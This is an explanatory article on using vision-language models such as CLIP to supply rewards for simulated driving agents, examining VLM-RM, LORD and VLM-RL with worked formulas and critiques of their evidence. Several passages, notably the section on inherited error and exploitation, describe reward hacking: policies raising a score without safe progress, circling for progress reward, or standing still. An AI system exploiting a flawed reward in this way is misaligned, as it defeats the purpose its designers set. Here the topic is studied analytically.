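# Vision-language models as the source of reward for simulated driving agents

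## How a vision-language model can supply the reward for a driving agent

A vision-language model (VLM) is a model trained on images and text together. Since 2024, several research groups have used VLMs to train simulated cars. The VLM judges an image of the traffic, a few lines of code turn that judgment into a number called the reward, and the car's controller learns to drive in ways that make the reward large. The VLM's judgments replace formulas that engineers write by hand and the opinions of people who watch the car drive. How well this works depends on how accurately the VLM judges traffic and how training handles its mistakes.

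### Reinforcement learning on a simulated road

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent here is a simulated car, and it acts in short time steps. At every step it receives an observation (a camera image, say, along with its own speed), and the policy, a trained function, turns that observation into steering, throttle and braking. The simulator then moves the traffic forward by one step and returns the reward, a single number. An episode is one drive from start to finish. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write the total reward of an episode, which researchers call the return, as

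G(τ) = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where τ is the whole drive, sₜ the state of the world at step t, aₜ the action and R the reward. Training changes the policy so as to raise the average of G over many drives. It has no other aim, so anything that the reward leaves out, the comfort of a passenger for instance, counts for nothing.

Most of the research on VLM rewards for driving uses one of two simulators. The lighter one, highway-env, puts the car on a multilane highway among other vehicles. The Farama Foundation's *Highway* page lists the default settings: four lanes, fifty vehicles, forty seconds of driving and a reward of −1 for a collision. Elsewhere in its documentation the Farama Foundation, which maintains the simulator, gives the usual form of the reward:

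R = a · (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min) − b · collision

Here v is the car's speed, "collision" is 1 in a crash and 0 otherwise, and a and b are weights that somebody has to choose.

CARLA (Car Learning to Act) simulates a three-dimensional city with pedestrians, intersections, traffic lights and weather. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, designed it to provide almost any measurement a hand-written reward might need, including the car's speed, the accumulated impact of collisions, the share of the car that overlaps a sidewalk or the wrong lane, and the exact position of every other road user. In their reinforcement learning experiment, an episode ended when the car reached its goal, hit something or ran out of time. The reward was a weighted sum of five terms, rising with speed and distance covered towards the goal, and falling with collision damage, overlap with the sidewalk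 and overlap with the opposite lane.

### Why the reward is hard to write

The difficulty starts with the weights. Under the highway formula, a car that drives b/a steps at top speed and then crashes earns the same total reward as a car that stays at minimum speed and never crashes. A small b therefore does little to discourage crashing, while with a very large b, a policy that still drives badly earns the most reward by hardly driving at all.

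Knox and colleagues examined how researchers had handled this trade-off in published rewards. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten closely, mostly by corresponding with the researchers. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the return of two hypothetical drives: one that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination, and one in which the car never leaves its parking place. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash the higher return.

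A second test asks how often a car may crash before its average return falls to that of a parked car. Take a reward that pays 10 for a completed trip, −10 for a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and 0 for staying parked. One completed trip cancels one crash, so a car that crashes once in every one and a half trip lengths scores as well as a car that stays at home. To demand a million completed trips per crash, the designer would have to set the crash at −10 million. None of the nine rewards set the bar as high as the estimated record of a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, and the strictest would have approved a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as that. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where the comparison is unfair.)

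A reasonable argument for lenient penalties is that a harsh one teaches an early, clumsy policy to stay put. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen. They propose fixing the true penalty at a level that would be acceptable on a real road, and training with a smaller, temporary weight that grows towards it as the driving improves.

Designers also add hints about how to drive, such as a bonus for keeping to the middle of the lane. Knox and colleagues found such hints in at least 13 of the 19 papers. The behaviour a hint rewards is usually good driving, but the policy collects the bonus even when it is not. One of the surveyed teams reported that its cars missed the best path around a track partly because the reward held them to the centre. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car's behaviour satisfied them. *A Comprehensive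 Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in CARLA, still lists sparse and poorly shaped rewards as a pervasive limitation. It adds that researchers usually combine several objectives into one number, which hides the trade-offs between them.

People can often tell which of two drives is better without being able to write down why, so an obvious alternative to a reward formula is to ask them. But nobody can rate every step of training. The experiment by Dosovitskiy and colleagues ran for 10 million steps, about 12 days of non-stop driving at ten frames a second, and they describe this as little data for a field in which hundreds of millions of steps are common. Researchers therefore gather human comparisons of short clips and train a separate reward model to predict them, which reduces the labour but still requires a lot of human feedback. In *Vision-Language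 Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid both the formula and the human labels by using a VLM that someone else had already trained.

### CLIP and cosine similarity

They chose CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) as the VLM. It contains two neural networks, one for images and one for text, which each output a vector (a list of numbers) in the same space. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports training CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Training takes a batch of N images with their N captions, then raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N wrong pairings, as the textbook chapter *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) explains. A batch of four has 4 true pairs and 12 wrong pairings.

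Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which equals their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. CLIP's vectors have hundreds of components, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the sentence "two cars have collided" has the vector (3, 4) and a picture of a crash has the vector (4, 3). The dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, both vectors have length 5, and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. A picture of an empty road with the vector (5, 0) has a dot product of 15 with the sentence and a similarity of 15/25 = 0.6. Doubling the crash vector to (8, 6) leaves its similarity at 0.96, because cosine similarity depends only on the vectors' directions.

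The scale runs from −1 to 1, and a value on it is not a probability, so the 0.6 for the empty road does not mean a 60 per cent chance of a collision. Training depends on the gap between 0.96 and 0.6. If the two pictures had nearly the same vector, the reward would barely change when the car crashed.

### VLM-RM

Rocamonde and colleagues' method, VLM-RM (vision-language model as reward model), uses CLIP without retraining it. Earlier researchers had used CLIP to reward robot arms, but had first retrained its image network on a dataset built for the task. In VLM-RM, the user writes one sentence describing the desired state, and CLIP's text network converts it to a vector once, before training begins. At each training step, the simulator renders an image, CLIP's image network converts it to a vector, and the cosine similarity of the two vectors is the reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning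 algorithm then uses this reward to train the agent.

An image contains much that has nothing to do with the task, such as the colour of the floor, and all of it affects the similarity. An optional second sentence is meant to reduce this effect. It describes the scene in its neutral state: "a humanoid robot", for example, next to the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling". Let g, b and s be the vectors of the goal sentence, the baseline sentence and the image, each scaled to length 1, and let L be the straight line through b and g. The reward becomes

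R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖ α · proj_L(s) + (1 − α) · s − g ‖²

where proj_L(s) is the point on L nearest to s, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the image vector moves towards that point. With α = 0 the formula gives plain cosine similarity again. With α = 1 only the position along the line from "robot" to "robot kneeling" counts.

In an example with three components, the baseline is (1, 0, 0), the goal is (0, 1, 0), and the third component represents an unusual background. An image of a kneeling robot against that background might have the vector (0, 0.8, 0.6). Its plain similarity to the goal is 0.8. The nearest point on the line is (0.1, 0.9, 0), and with α = 1 the reward rises to 0.99. Projecting onto the line can also remove something relevant, since two short sentences may not capture everything about the task, so Rocamonde and colleagues treat α as a setting to tune.

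The researchers began with two standard toy problems. In CartPole, a cart has to keep a pole upright, and the CLIP reward was correctly highest when the pole was vertical. In MountainCar, a car has to get to the top of a hill. The reward peaked in roughly the right place, but its slope was so irregular that no agent learned the task until the researchers drew the hill and the car with realistic textures. They suspect that the plain line drawing was too unlike the photographs in CLIP's training data. The same problem could arise in driving research, where the image is often a schematic map of the road seen from above.

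Rocamonde and colleagues removed CartPole's usual rule that an episode ends when the pole falls. Under that rule, any positive reward would teach the agent to balance, because longer episodes collect more reward. Driving episodes similarly tend to end early when the car crashes. A similarity score that is always positive therefore rewards the car for not crashing, even if the score carries no information about traffic, and the car can avoid crashing most easily by staying still.

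The main experiment used a simulated humanoid robot and eight poses, each described in one sentence. No formula for success existed, so one of the researchers watched 100 episodes per pose and counted an episode as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of it. Kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising the arms and doing the splits reached 100 per cent. Hands on hips reached 64 per cent, while standing on one leg and crossing the arms stayed at 0. Relying on a single rater with a stake in the result is a weak way to measure success, as the paper acknowledges, though most of these poses leave little room for interpretation. The result is more convincing because the rater judged the version of each pose's policy with the highest CLIP reward across four training runs, where a high score for the wrong behaviour was most likely to appear.

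The success depended heavily on how the simulator rendered the scene and on the size of the CLIP model. With the simulator's original textures and camera angle, the robot knelt successfully only 36 per cent of the time; new textures raised this to 91 per cent, and a better camera angle then raised it to 100. Model size had a still larger effect. In two training runs per model, the robot never learned to kneel with any of three smaller models, but succeeded every time with the largest one publicly available. The researchers also compared all four models' scores with human labels on a fixed set of images, and found that agreement improved smoothly with size. Steady improvement in the scores thus produced a sudden jump in the robot's success, and the researchers could not have predicted from the scores what model size it would require.

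All eight tasks are poses. *MVR* (2026), a later paper on video rewards that still uses VLM-RM as a baseline, describes them as static. One still image is enough to check whether a robot is kneeling, but not how a car is driving, because a car waiting in its lane and a car passing through the same spot at speed can produce the same picture. RoboCLIP, the other baseline in *MVR*, compares a whole video with the text, but gives its reward only once, at the end of the episode. When researchers later used image-text similarity as the only reward in CARLA, their cars ended up standing still.

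### Other ways for language to enter the reward

VLM-RM scores an image against a sentence. Another approach, which *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) calls orthogonal, is to have a language model write the reward function as code. In *Generating and Evolving Reward Functions for Highway Driving with Large Language Models* (2024), Han, Yang and colleagues gave a language model the source code of the highway-env simulator and a description of the task. They trained a policy on each reward function the model wrote, then gave it results such as collision rates to use in the next revision. Agents trained on the resulting rewards had an average success rate 22 per cent higher than those trained on the simulator's default reward. However, success meant 40 decision steps without a collision, so a car can succeed by driving slowly.

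*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) also used GPT-4 to write reward code, but had people decide which code to keep. In each generation, ten evaluators each compared twenty pairs of driving videos, and their choices were converted into scores using Elo, the rating system for chess players. GPT-4 then altered or combined the better functions, using a prompt that included the evaluators' comments. The human feedback shapes the code between rounds of training, and the finished function computes the reward from simulator data such as speed, without a model judging images at any stage.

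The remaining option is to question a generative VLM, which takes images and answers in words. It might be asked to rate the danger of a scene on a scale of ten, or to pick which of two clips shows the better driving, and a program then converts the answer to a number. A question can include conditions that a caption cannot, such as that the light is red or that the car intends to turn left. However, each judgment requires a slow query, and the answer is often coarse. Hazra and colleagues raise both objections to an earlier experiment in which a language model issued yes-or-no rewards in negotiation games. A grader that is accurate on recordings can also fail once a policy is trained to maximize its scores, and the early evidence has a gap here. Rocamonde and colleagues mention a team that retrained Flamingo, a generative VLM, to detect whether an agent had completed its task, and point out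 that the team never trained a policy on the detector's answers.

### Inherited error, exploitation and failure to learn

At least three faults can leave a car motionless in its lane at the end of training, and a video of the car does not show which one is responsible.

The first possibility is inherited error, in which the VLM scores ordinary traffic wrongly and the policy learns the mistake. Researchers can check for this without a training run by having people label images from ordinary drives and comparing the labels with the scores. Rocamonde and colleagues made this comparison for kneeling using EPIC distance, which for tasks of this kind reduces to √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the CLIP score and a human yes-or-no label. The distance is 0 for perfect agreement and about 0.71 for no correlation. The robot that never crossed its arms may be a case of inherited error.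 Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP gives nearly the same score to a robot with crossed arms as to one that is just standing, but they did not establish this.

In exploitation, the policy finds behaviour that raises the score without the safety or progress that the score was meant to measure. The evidence for it is that the VLM's score climbs during training while an independent measure, such as collisions together with distance covered, stays level or gets worse. The measure has to include distance because a parked car can avoid collisions without making any progress. Hand-written rewards have the same weakness. Knox and colleagues describe the common case of an agent that drives in circles to keep collecting a reward for progress and never reaches its destination. They dislike the usual name for this, "reward hacking", because it implies that the agent is at fault for correctly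 optimising a flawed reward.

When the score stays low or flat throughout training, the policy has failed to learn the behaviour that the VLM would reward, so what the policy does is weak evidence of how well the VLM judges. MountainCar without textures is probably an example, since the reward was highest at the top of the hill and the car could not learn to get there. Standing on one leg may be another, because the simulated robot has round feet that may make the pose physically impossible.

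The kneeling experiment shows that a success rate alone reveals little about whether a failure comes from inherited error or reward hacking. Three CLIP models ended at 0 per cent. Their scores separated kneeling from other poses less well than the largest model's did, which suggests inherited error. But Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *VLM-RM*, a blog post by members of the same team, report that smaller CLIP models in preliminary experiments produced some behaviour that looked like reward hacking, which disappeared with bigger models. They call the robustness of such rewards under optimisation the first major open question. The two faults can also occur together, since a policy can exploit a score only where the score is wrong. Inherited error involves wrong scores in traffic that any driver would meet, while reward hacking involves wrong scores in situations that came up only because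 training steered the car towards them.

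## LORD: rewarding distance from the sentence "a collision is happening"

*LORD*, short for "Large models based Opposite Reward Design" (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2024), measures how closely simulated traffic resembles a collision and rewards the driving policy for being unlike one. It uses a collision as the reference because "drive safely" doesn't describe a recognisable picture in the way "a humanoid robot kneeling" does. A car can be safe in a queue, on an empty road or halfway through overtaking a truck. The team, at Bosch's research centres in North America, released the preprint in March 2024 and published the paper in February 2025 at WACV, a computer vision conference (Ye and colleagues, 2025).

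### Why the goal is a collision

Because infinitely many traffic situations count as safe, Ye and colleagues conclude that the distance between the vector for "ego is driving safely" and the vector for any particular scene is not meaningful ("ego" is the car that the policy controls). A collision is easy to picture, and they expect a pretrained model to recognise one too, so they replace the desired goal with an undesired one, "a collision is happening". *VLM-RL* (2024), a later paper on driving in CARLA, also objects that "drive safely" is too abstract and context-dependent for these models.

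A crash clearly has a more definite appearance than safe driving, but a model's scores for the crash sentence may not teach a car to drive, because very few of the scored images show a crash. In the Farama Foundation's source code for highway-env, the episode ends as soon as the car crashes, so the policy receives at most one reward per episode for an image of a collision. All its other rewards are for images of cars that have not collided. To teach the car to brake in time, the score has to change as the gap to the vehicle ahead closes, while "a collision is happening" is still false.

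### The reward and its three versions

LORD reverses VLM-RM's reward. With o(t) as the vector of the observation at time step t and g as that of the goal sentence, the reward is

r(t) = 1 − cos(o(t), g)

In the earlier two-component CLIP example, the crash picture had a similarity of 0.96 to the crash sentence, and the empty road had a similarity of 0.6. LORD's reward would be 0.04 for the crash and 0.4 for the empty road.

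Ye and colleagues built three versions that give the model different inputs. In the image version, CLIP receives a 224-by-224-pixel image centred on the car. The video version uses the latest 30 frames, which cover two seconds, to capture speed as well. Its model, S3D, learned to match video with text by training on short clips of people demonstrating everyday tasks.

The text version uses SentenceBERT, a language model that turns sentences into vectors. To write these sentences, a program finds vehicles in the car's own lane and the lanes beside it, up to five seconds' travel away. It calculates the time to collision for each by dividing the distance by the speed at which the gap is closing. If a vehicle is 20 metres ahead and 5 metres per second slower, the time to collision is 4 seconds, and the program writes "A collision will be happening in 4s." If the time to collision in the car's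 own lane is 5 seconds or more, it writes "No foreseeable collision in 5s." It adds similar sentences about what would happen after a lane change.

The text version uses a formula, not a model, to calculate risk from exact simulator data. SentenceBERT only turns the resulting sentence into a number. That step can still go wrong, since both sentences contain the word "collision" and nothing in the method guarantees that two seconds will score as more dangerous than four. Even a good result for the text version is little evidence that a model can see danger on a road.

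Highway-env draws vehicles as plain rectangles, green for the ego car and blue for the others, and turns them red when they crash. Ye and colleagues thought these pictures were too unlike the models' training data, a problem Rocamonde and colleagues had also suspected with the untextured MountainCar. For the two visual versions of LORD, Ye and colleagues replaced the rectangles with more realistic car images, white for the ego car and blue for the others, removed the background, and changed the goal sentence to "White car collides with a blue car." They did not retrain any of the models. They give no results for the original rectangles, so the effect of the redrawing is unknown.

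The policy's input is a table of the positions, speeds and headings of nearby vehicles, not these pictures or sentences. Once a second, it chooses whether to change lane or speed. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trains the policy on LORD's reward, and the large model is no longer needed once training ends.

### The highway experiment

Ye and colleagues trained every reinforcement learning policy on four lanes at a vehicle density of 2, in episodes of up to 60 seconds. They tested the policies in that setting and on five lanes at densities of 2.5 and 3, which were not used in training. *ADRD* (2025), which uses similar settings, describes density as the number of vehicles per unit length of lane. Each test consisted of 17 episodes, with a different random seed determining the traffic in each. An episode succeeded if the car drove for 30 steps,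 or 30 seconds, without a collision.

They compared LORD with three other methods. GRAD, from Xi and Sukthankar's *A Graph Representation for Autonomous Driving*, summarises the traffic as a graph that includes the estimated future paths of other vehicles. Its reward is 0.2 for every step survived plus up to 0.8 for speed. The "constant" baseline gives only a fixed reward for each step survived. *DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model instead of reinforcement learning. The model reads a description of the traffic, retrieves similar situations from a memory and picks each action.

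The 2024 preprint reports success rates as percentages. Converted to episodes, they are:

| Method | 4 lanes, density 2 (training setting) | 5 lanes, density 2.5 | 5 lanes, density 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LORD, image | 17 of 17 | 15 of 17 | 11 of 17 |
| LORD, video | 17 of 17 | 15 of 17 | 14 of 17 |
| LORD, text | 17 of 17 | 16 of 17 | 10 of 17 |
| Constant reward | 17 of 17 | 15 of 17 | 9 of 17 |
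| GRAD | 16 of 17 | 15 of 17 | 10 of 17 |
| DiLu | 70% | 65% | 35% |

Each episode accounts for 5.88 percentage points, so the 5.88-point lead over GRAD that Ye and colleagues report in the training setting is a difference of one crash. The image version's lead over GRAD in the densest traffic is the same size.

DiLu's percentages do not convert into seventeenths, and the first and last match the results Wen and colleagues reported from ten test scenarios per setting, so the comparison is between two separate experiments. GRAD, which was tested in both, succeeded 69 per cent of the time on four lanes at density 2 in DiLu's paper and 94 per cent in LORD's. The two teams gave GRAD different speeds to choose from (10 to 32 in one case, 20 to 40 in the other) and scaled its speed reward to match. This may or may not explain the whole 25-point difference, which is larger than the gap between GRAD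 and any version of LORD in the table.

LORD's clearest advantage is in the densest traffic, where the video version had 14 successes against 9 for the constant reward. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, two equally good policies would differ at least this much by chance about 14 per cent of the time. For the image version's 11 successes against 9, the figure is about 73 per cent. These calculations treat the episodes as independent, although every method faced the same list of seeds. Comparing the results seed by seed would be more precise, but the paper gives only totals.

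These percentages also don't reflect the role of chance in training, which can make two policies trained on the same reward turn out differently. The 17 seeds vary the traffic during the test, and Ye and colleagues report no repeated training runs. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how good these particular policies are than of how good a policy each reward usually produces.

### "White car drives safely"

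To test their argument about language, Ye and colleagues trained three more policies with a desired goal: "White car drives safely" for images and video, and "Ego is driving safely" for text. The reward was now the similarity itself, as in VLM-RM. The successes out of 17 were:

| Version | Goal | 4 lanes, density 2 | 5 lanes, density 2.5 | 5 lanes, density 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | collision | 17 | 15 | 11 |
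| Image | drives safely | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Video | collision | 17 | 15 | 14 |
| Video | drives safely | 17 | 13 | 10 |
| Text | collision | 17 | 16 | 10 |
| Text | drives safely | 17 | 13 | 4 |

The collision goal did better in seven of the nine comparisons and tied in the other two. This consistency is better evidence for it than any single row, because each row is based on few episodes.

With images, rewarding the desired goal worked worse than giving a constant reward, which carries no information about traffic. The policy trained on the constant reward succeeded in all 17 episodes in the training setting, 15 in the middle one and 9 in the densest. The policy trained on CLIP's score for "White car drives safely" succeeded in 12, 8 and 5. Both policies had the same simulator, observations and algorithm, so unless a training run was unlucky, CLIP's scores made the policy worse.

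This looks like inherited error. Ye and colleagues offer a more specific account. They write that policies trained on the desired goal learned to accelerate and ignored the importance of avoiding collisions. Their own figures allow a check. Besides successes, they report the average distance D that the car covered and its average total E under GRAD's reward. At v metres per second, that reward pays 0.2 + 0.8 × (v − 20)/20 per step, which simplifies to 0.04v − 0.6. Adding up over T steps of one second gives E = 0.04D − 0.6T, and so

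T = (0.04D − E) / 0.6

For the constant reward in the training setting, where D is 610.17 and E is 6.39, T is 30.0, as expected when every car survives all 30 steps. In the middle setting, the image policy trained on "drives safely" lasted about 26 steps at an average of 24.6 metres per second, while the one trained on the collision goal averaged 23.1. GRAD's policy averaged about 33 metres per second in the same traffic and crashed in only 2 of 17 episodes, so a difference of 1.5 metres per second is unlikely to explain 9 crashes. The policy was probably changing lane at bad moments or failing to brake, though the paper does not break the crashes down by cause.

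The statistical support is weakest in the densest traffic. In comparisons with the constant reward, chance alone would produce a gap as large as that between 12 and 17 about 4 per cent of the time, and one as large as that between 8 and 15 about 3 per cent of the time. For the gap between 5 and 9 in the densest traffic, the figure is about 30 per cent. Survival times also weaken that comparison. The "drives safely" policy crashed more often than the constant-reward policy but lasted slightly longer on average, about 22 steps against 21. The case for inherited error therefore rests mainly on the two easier settings, and on one trained policy.

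The scores would provide direct evidence. Ye and colleagues plot the rewards for different traffic situations under their collision goal, but not under "drives safely", and they do not compare CLIP's scores with human labels. Without a record of how the score changed during training, we also cannot rule out that the agent exploited the reward or failed to learn.

The text version shows more clearly how accurate information can be converted into a poor reward. Its program calculated the time to collision correctly, but SentenceBERT's measure of similarity to the goal sentence didn't guide the policy well in heavy traffic. The policy trained on "Ego is driving safely" succeeded 17 times in the easiest traffic but only 4 times in the densest, where it survived about 14 steps on average.

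### How much of LORD is a bonus for surviving

The comparison between the two goals changed the formula as well as the sentence. Write s(t) for the similarity to the collision sentence at step t. Over an episode of T steps, and leaving aside the discount that reinforcement learning usually applies to later rewards, LORD's total is

G = Σₜ (1 − s(t)) = T − Σₜ s(t)

T is the constant baseline, a reward of 1 for every step survived. Only the sum after the minus sign comes from the large model. When the goal is "drives safely", the total is the sum of the similarities, without T. Ye and colleagues therefore removed a survival bonus at the same time as they changed the sentence.

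An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that all similarities, for either sentence, lie between 0.2 and 0.3. LORD then pays between 0.7 and 0.8 per step. A car that completes 60 steps with the worst possible scores collects 42, and a car with the best possible scores needs 53 steps to beat it. Under the "drives safely" reward, which pays between 0.2 and 0.3, the full episode with the worst scores collects 12, and a car with the best scores overtakes that total after 41 steps. It can crash 19 steps early and still come out ahead. The model's errors are equally large in both cases, but LORD's formula leaves them less room to outweigh survival. (Were the similarity to "drives safely" to fall below zero, every further step would cost reward, and the policy would gain by crashing at once.)

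Part of the collision goal's advantage may therefore come from the "1 −" in its formula. Ye and colleagues could have isolated the effect of the sentence by rewarding 1 plus the similarity to "drives safely". CLIP's scores for that sentence were still unhelpful, since a policy with no scores did better, but this possibility weakens the inference that models understand "collision" but not "safely".

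The paper comes closest to showing what the model contributes in its plot of reward values. Each point is one traffic situation, placed by the distance to the nearest vehicle ahead and the difference in speed, with collisions in red. Most collisions cluster where the gap is small and the ego car is faster. According to Ye and colleagues, all three versions give lower rewards there, and the reward also declines as the time to collision shortens, especially at close range. So the reward does seem to signal danger before impact, which the argument from "collision" alone did not guarantee. They concede that the pattern is less clear when the vehicle ahead is distant or pulling away, where some collisions also occur. The text version also takes the time to collision with the vehicle ahead as input, so the agreement is least informative for that version.

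Their description gives the direction of these differences but not their size relative to the average reward, which determines how far LORD departs from a flat bonus. The same plot shows GRAD's reward staying high even in a collision, and Ye and colleagues object that such a reward does not encourage safe driving. In training, though, GRAD's policy loses all the reward it would have earned in the rest of the episode if it crashes. It succeeded 16 times out of 17 in the training setting, and the policy trained with a constant reward succeeded all 17 times. These results show that a policy can learn to avoid collisions there without any signal that identifies one.

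The large model did change how the cars drove. In the training setting, the constant-reward policy averaged 20.3 metres per second, barely above 20, the lowest target speed available. LORD's policies averaged 21.0 with video, 22.7 with text and 23.1 with images. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that their reward motivates faster driving. However, the collision sentence doesn't mention speed, and a still image doesn't show it. The cars may have driven faster because overtaking brought them to emptier stretches of road, which look less like a collision.

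The reward needed a conventional speed term to produce fast driving. When Ye and colleagues added one to the text version, its average speed in the training setting rose to about 32 metres per second, but it crashed once in 17 episodes. In the densest traffic, this version succeeded 11 times, one more than GRAD, and covered an average of 716 metres, compared with GRAD's 665.

The video result is the best reason to think that LORD improves safety beyond the effect of the bonus. In the densest traffic, its policy survived about 27 steps on average, against 21 for the constant reward, and S3D can in principle detect vehicles closing on each other. Repeated training runs would show whether the advantage is stable. A control that gives each image the score of another image picked at random would show whether the advantage depends on what the model detects, because shuffling the scores keeps the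 reward's average and spread but removes its connection to the traffic.

The experiment is also a limited test of reward exploitation, because the lowest target speed was 72 kilometres per hour and no policy could collect the survival bonus by standing still. Even at that speed, a policy optimised only for survival covered 600 metres in 30 seconds and counted as a success.

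## VLM-RL: turning the contrast between two sentences into a target speed

LORD scored each scene against a single sentence. In December 2024, Zilin Huang, Zihao Sheng and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Purdue University published *VLM-RL*, which uses CLIP to score each picture against two sentences, one about a clear road and one about a crash. It converts the result into a target speed, and the car earns more reward the closer it keeps to that speed. *Transportation Research Part C* accepted the paper in August 2025, according to the *VLM-RL* model card, and the team released the trained weights a month later.

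### From two similarities to one reward

The experiments use CARLA. At each step the policy receives a bird's-eye-view map of the drivable area, lane boundaries and other vehicles. It also receives the car's steering, throttle and speed, and the next 15 points of its route. It outputs one number for steering and one for throttle or brake, which gives it finer control than LORD's policy had. The policy trains in Town 2, a compact European-style town, among 20 other cars on autopilot. An episode ends when the car hits something, strays more than 3 metres from the centre line, stays below 1 kilometre per hour for more than 90 seconds, or covers 3,000 metres.

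The positive goal is "the road is clear with no car accidents" and the negative goal is "two cars have collided with each other on the road". Let p be the picture's cosine similarity to the positive goal and n its similarity to the negative one. The contrast score is half the difference:

c = 0.5 · p − 0.5 · n

Subtraction has the advantage of cancelling changes that affect both similarities equally. If an odd texture lowers both by 0.02, a reward built on one sentence changes, while c stays the same. VLM-RM's baseline sentence served a similar purpose. With all vectors scaled to length 1, c depends only on how far the picture lies along the direction from the collision sentence to the clear-road sentence. VLM-RM with α = 1 and the collision sentence as its baseline would rank pictures in the same order, provided none lay beyond the goal.

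Huang and colleagues then cut c off at −0.03 and 0, stretch that band to run from 0 to 1, and multiply by the maximum speed:

z = (clip(c, −0.03, 0) + 0.03) / 0.03

v_target = z · v_max

r_speed = 1 − |v − v_target| / v_max

Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.21 to the clear-road sentence and 0.23 to the collision sentence. The score is 0.5 × (0.21 − 0.23) = −0.01 and z is 0.02/0.03, so the target is two thirds of maximum speed. In the table, the similarity to the collision sentence changes while the other stays at 0.21.

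| Similarity to "collided" | Score c | Target speed | Speed term, parked car | Speed term, car at v_max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0 | v_max | 0 | 1 |
| 0.23 | −0.01 | ⅔ v_max | ⅓ | ⅔ |
| 0.25 | −0.02 | ⅓ v_max | ⅔ | ⅓ |
| 0.27 | −0.03 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A change of 0.01 in the score therefore moves the target speed by a third of v_max, which would be 10 kilometres per hour if v_max were 30. A change of 0.06 in one similarity, on a scale from −1 to 1, moves the target across its whole range, from full speed to standstill.

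This sensitivity weakens a mathematical argument in the paper's appendix. Huang and colleagues prove that c cannot change by more than the image vector does, and conclude that two sentences make the policy more robust to disturbances than one. But the same bound holds for a single sentence, so it is no reason to prefer two. Dividing by 0.03 also multiplies the bound by about 33 before the score is used to set the target speed. A better argument for two sentences is that disturbances shared by both similarity scores cancel.

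The speed term is one of four factors:

R = r_speed · f_centre · f_angle · f_stability

The other three terms are hand-written and measure how close the car is to the middle of its lane, how well it points along the road, and how steadily it holds its lateral position. Each lies between 0 and 1. Because the terms are multiplied, a car with a speed term of 0.9 and a centring term of 0.5 earns at most 0.45, whereas in a weighted sum good speed could make up for poor lane position. Since R is never negative, a car that crashes loses whatever reward it would have earned in the rest of the episode, much as it did under LORD. The paper's full formula adds a reward of 1 for completing the task, although its training pseudocode stores only R.

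The pseudocode departs from the equations in two other places. One listing sets z to 1 minus the clipped score, which would keep the target at or slightly above v_max in every scene. A car stopped behind an obstacle would then earn almost nothing, yet the paper describes such a car earning its highest reward. The other listing computes z correctly but multiplies v_max by c instead of z, so a score of −0.01 would give a target just below zero. A policy trained that way should learn to stand still, yet the paper's trained policy averaged 17.4 kilometres per hour. Both are probably misprints, and the equations above are the version that fits the results.

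CLIP is too slow to score every picture as the simulation runs. The training algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), learns from a store of past steps, so the program can score stored pictures in batches and fill in the rewards later. The policy doesn't need the reward to choose an action, and after training it drives without CLIP.

### Which picture CLIP scores

The paper is less clear about which images CLIP receives. This matters because CLIP may score schematic images poorly, as the untextured MountainCar example suggested.

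CLIP appears to score CARLA camera images rather than the colour-coded map from which the policy drives. Huang and colleagues write that they resize the camera images to 224 by 224 pixels for CLIP, and their pseudocode stores a raw image for CLIP separately from the processed information for the policy. The camera's viewpoint is less clear. They mention an on-board camera, but describe the pictures as bird's-eye views when they compare CLIP models on a side collision. A colour camera looking down on the car would fit both descriptions.

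*Physics-Informed Reward Framework for Vision-Language Driven Safe Autonomous Driving* (2026), a later project by Yang, Feng and colleagues, used that arrangement, with a virtual camera 6.4 metres above the car. It reuses VLM-RL's two sentences, CLIP model and band, so VLM-RL most likely also used a rendered colour picture from above. Such a picture is closer to a photograph than highway-env's rectangles are, though few photographs of traffic are taken from that angle.

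In either case the image is a still, so it shows no speeds. The target speed partly makes up for this, because the simulator supplies the car's actual speed to compare it with. The speeds of other vehicles remain missing, so the image gets the same score whether a car 10 metres ahead is pulling away or braking hard, unless its brake lights affect the similarity.

### The theorem and the reward used in training

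Huang and colleagues offer a theorem on the effectiveness of the contrast score. They assume that CLIP's vectors accurately capture the content of the pictures and sentences. They argue that a policy that maximises the score will then become both more similar to the positive goal and less similar to the negative one, and so learn desirable driving and avoid undesirable driving.

The assumption rules out inherited error from the start, and even if we grant it, the conclusion does not follow. Suppose the similarity to the clear-road sentence falls from 0.21 to 0.19 while the similarity to the collision sentence falls from 0.23 to 0.19. The score rises from −0.01 to 0, even though the picture looks less like a clear road. A picture that resembles neither sentence can therefore score well.

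A larger problem is that the policy in the experiments maximises R rather than c, and R rewards the car for matching a target speed that c determines. Suppose one car is driving at half of maximum speed on a clear road with a score of 0, and another is standing still in a scene with a score of −0.03. The proof ranks the clear road higher, but in training the car on that road gets a speed term of 0.5 and the stationary car gets 1. Any car that keeps exactly to its target speed gets the full speed term, however dangerous the scene looks, so the reward gives it no direct reason to leave a dangerous scene for a safe one.

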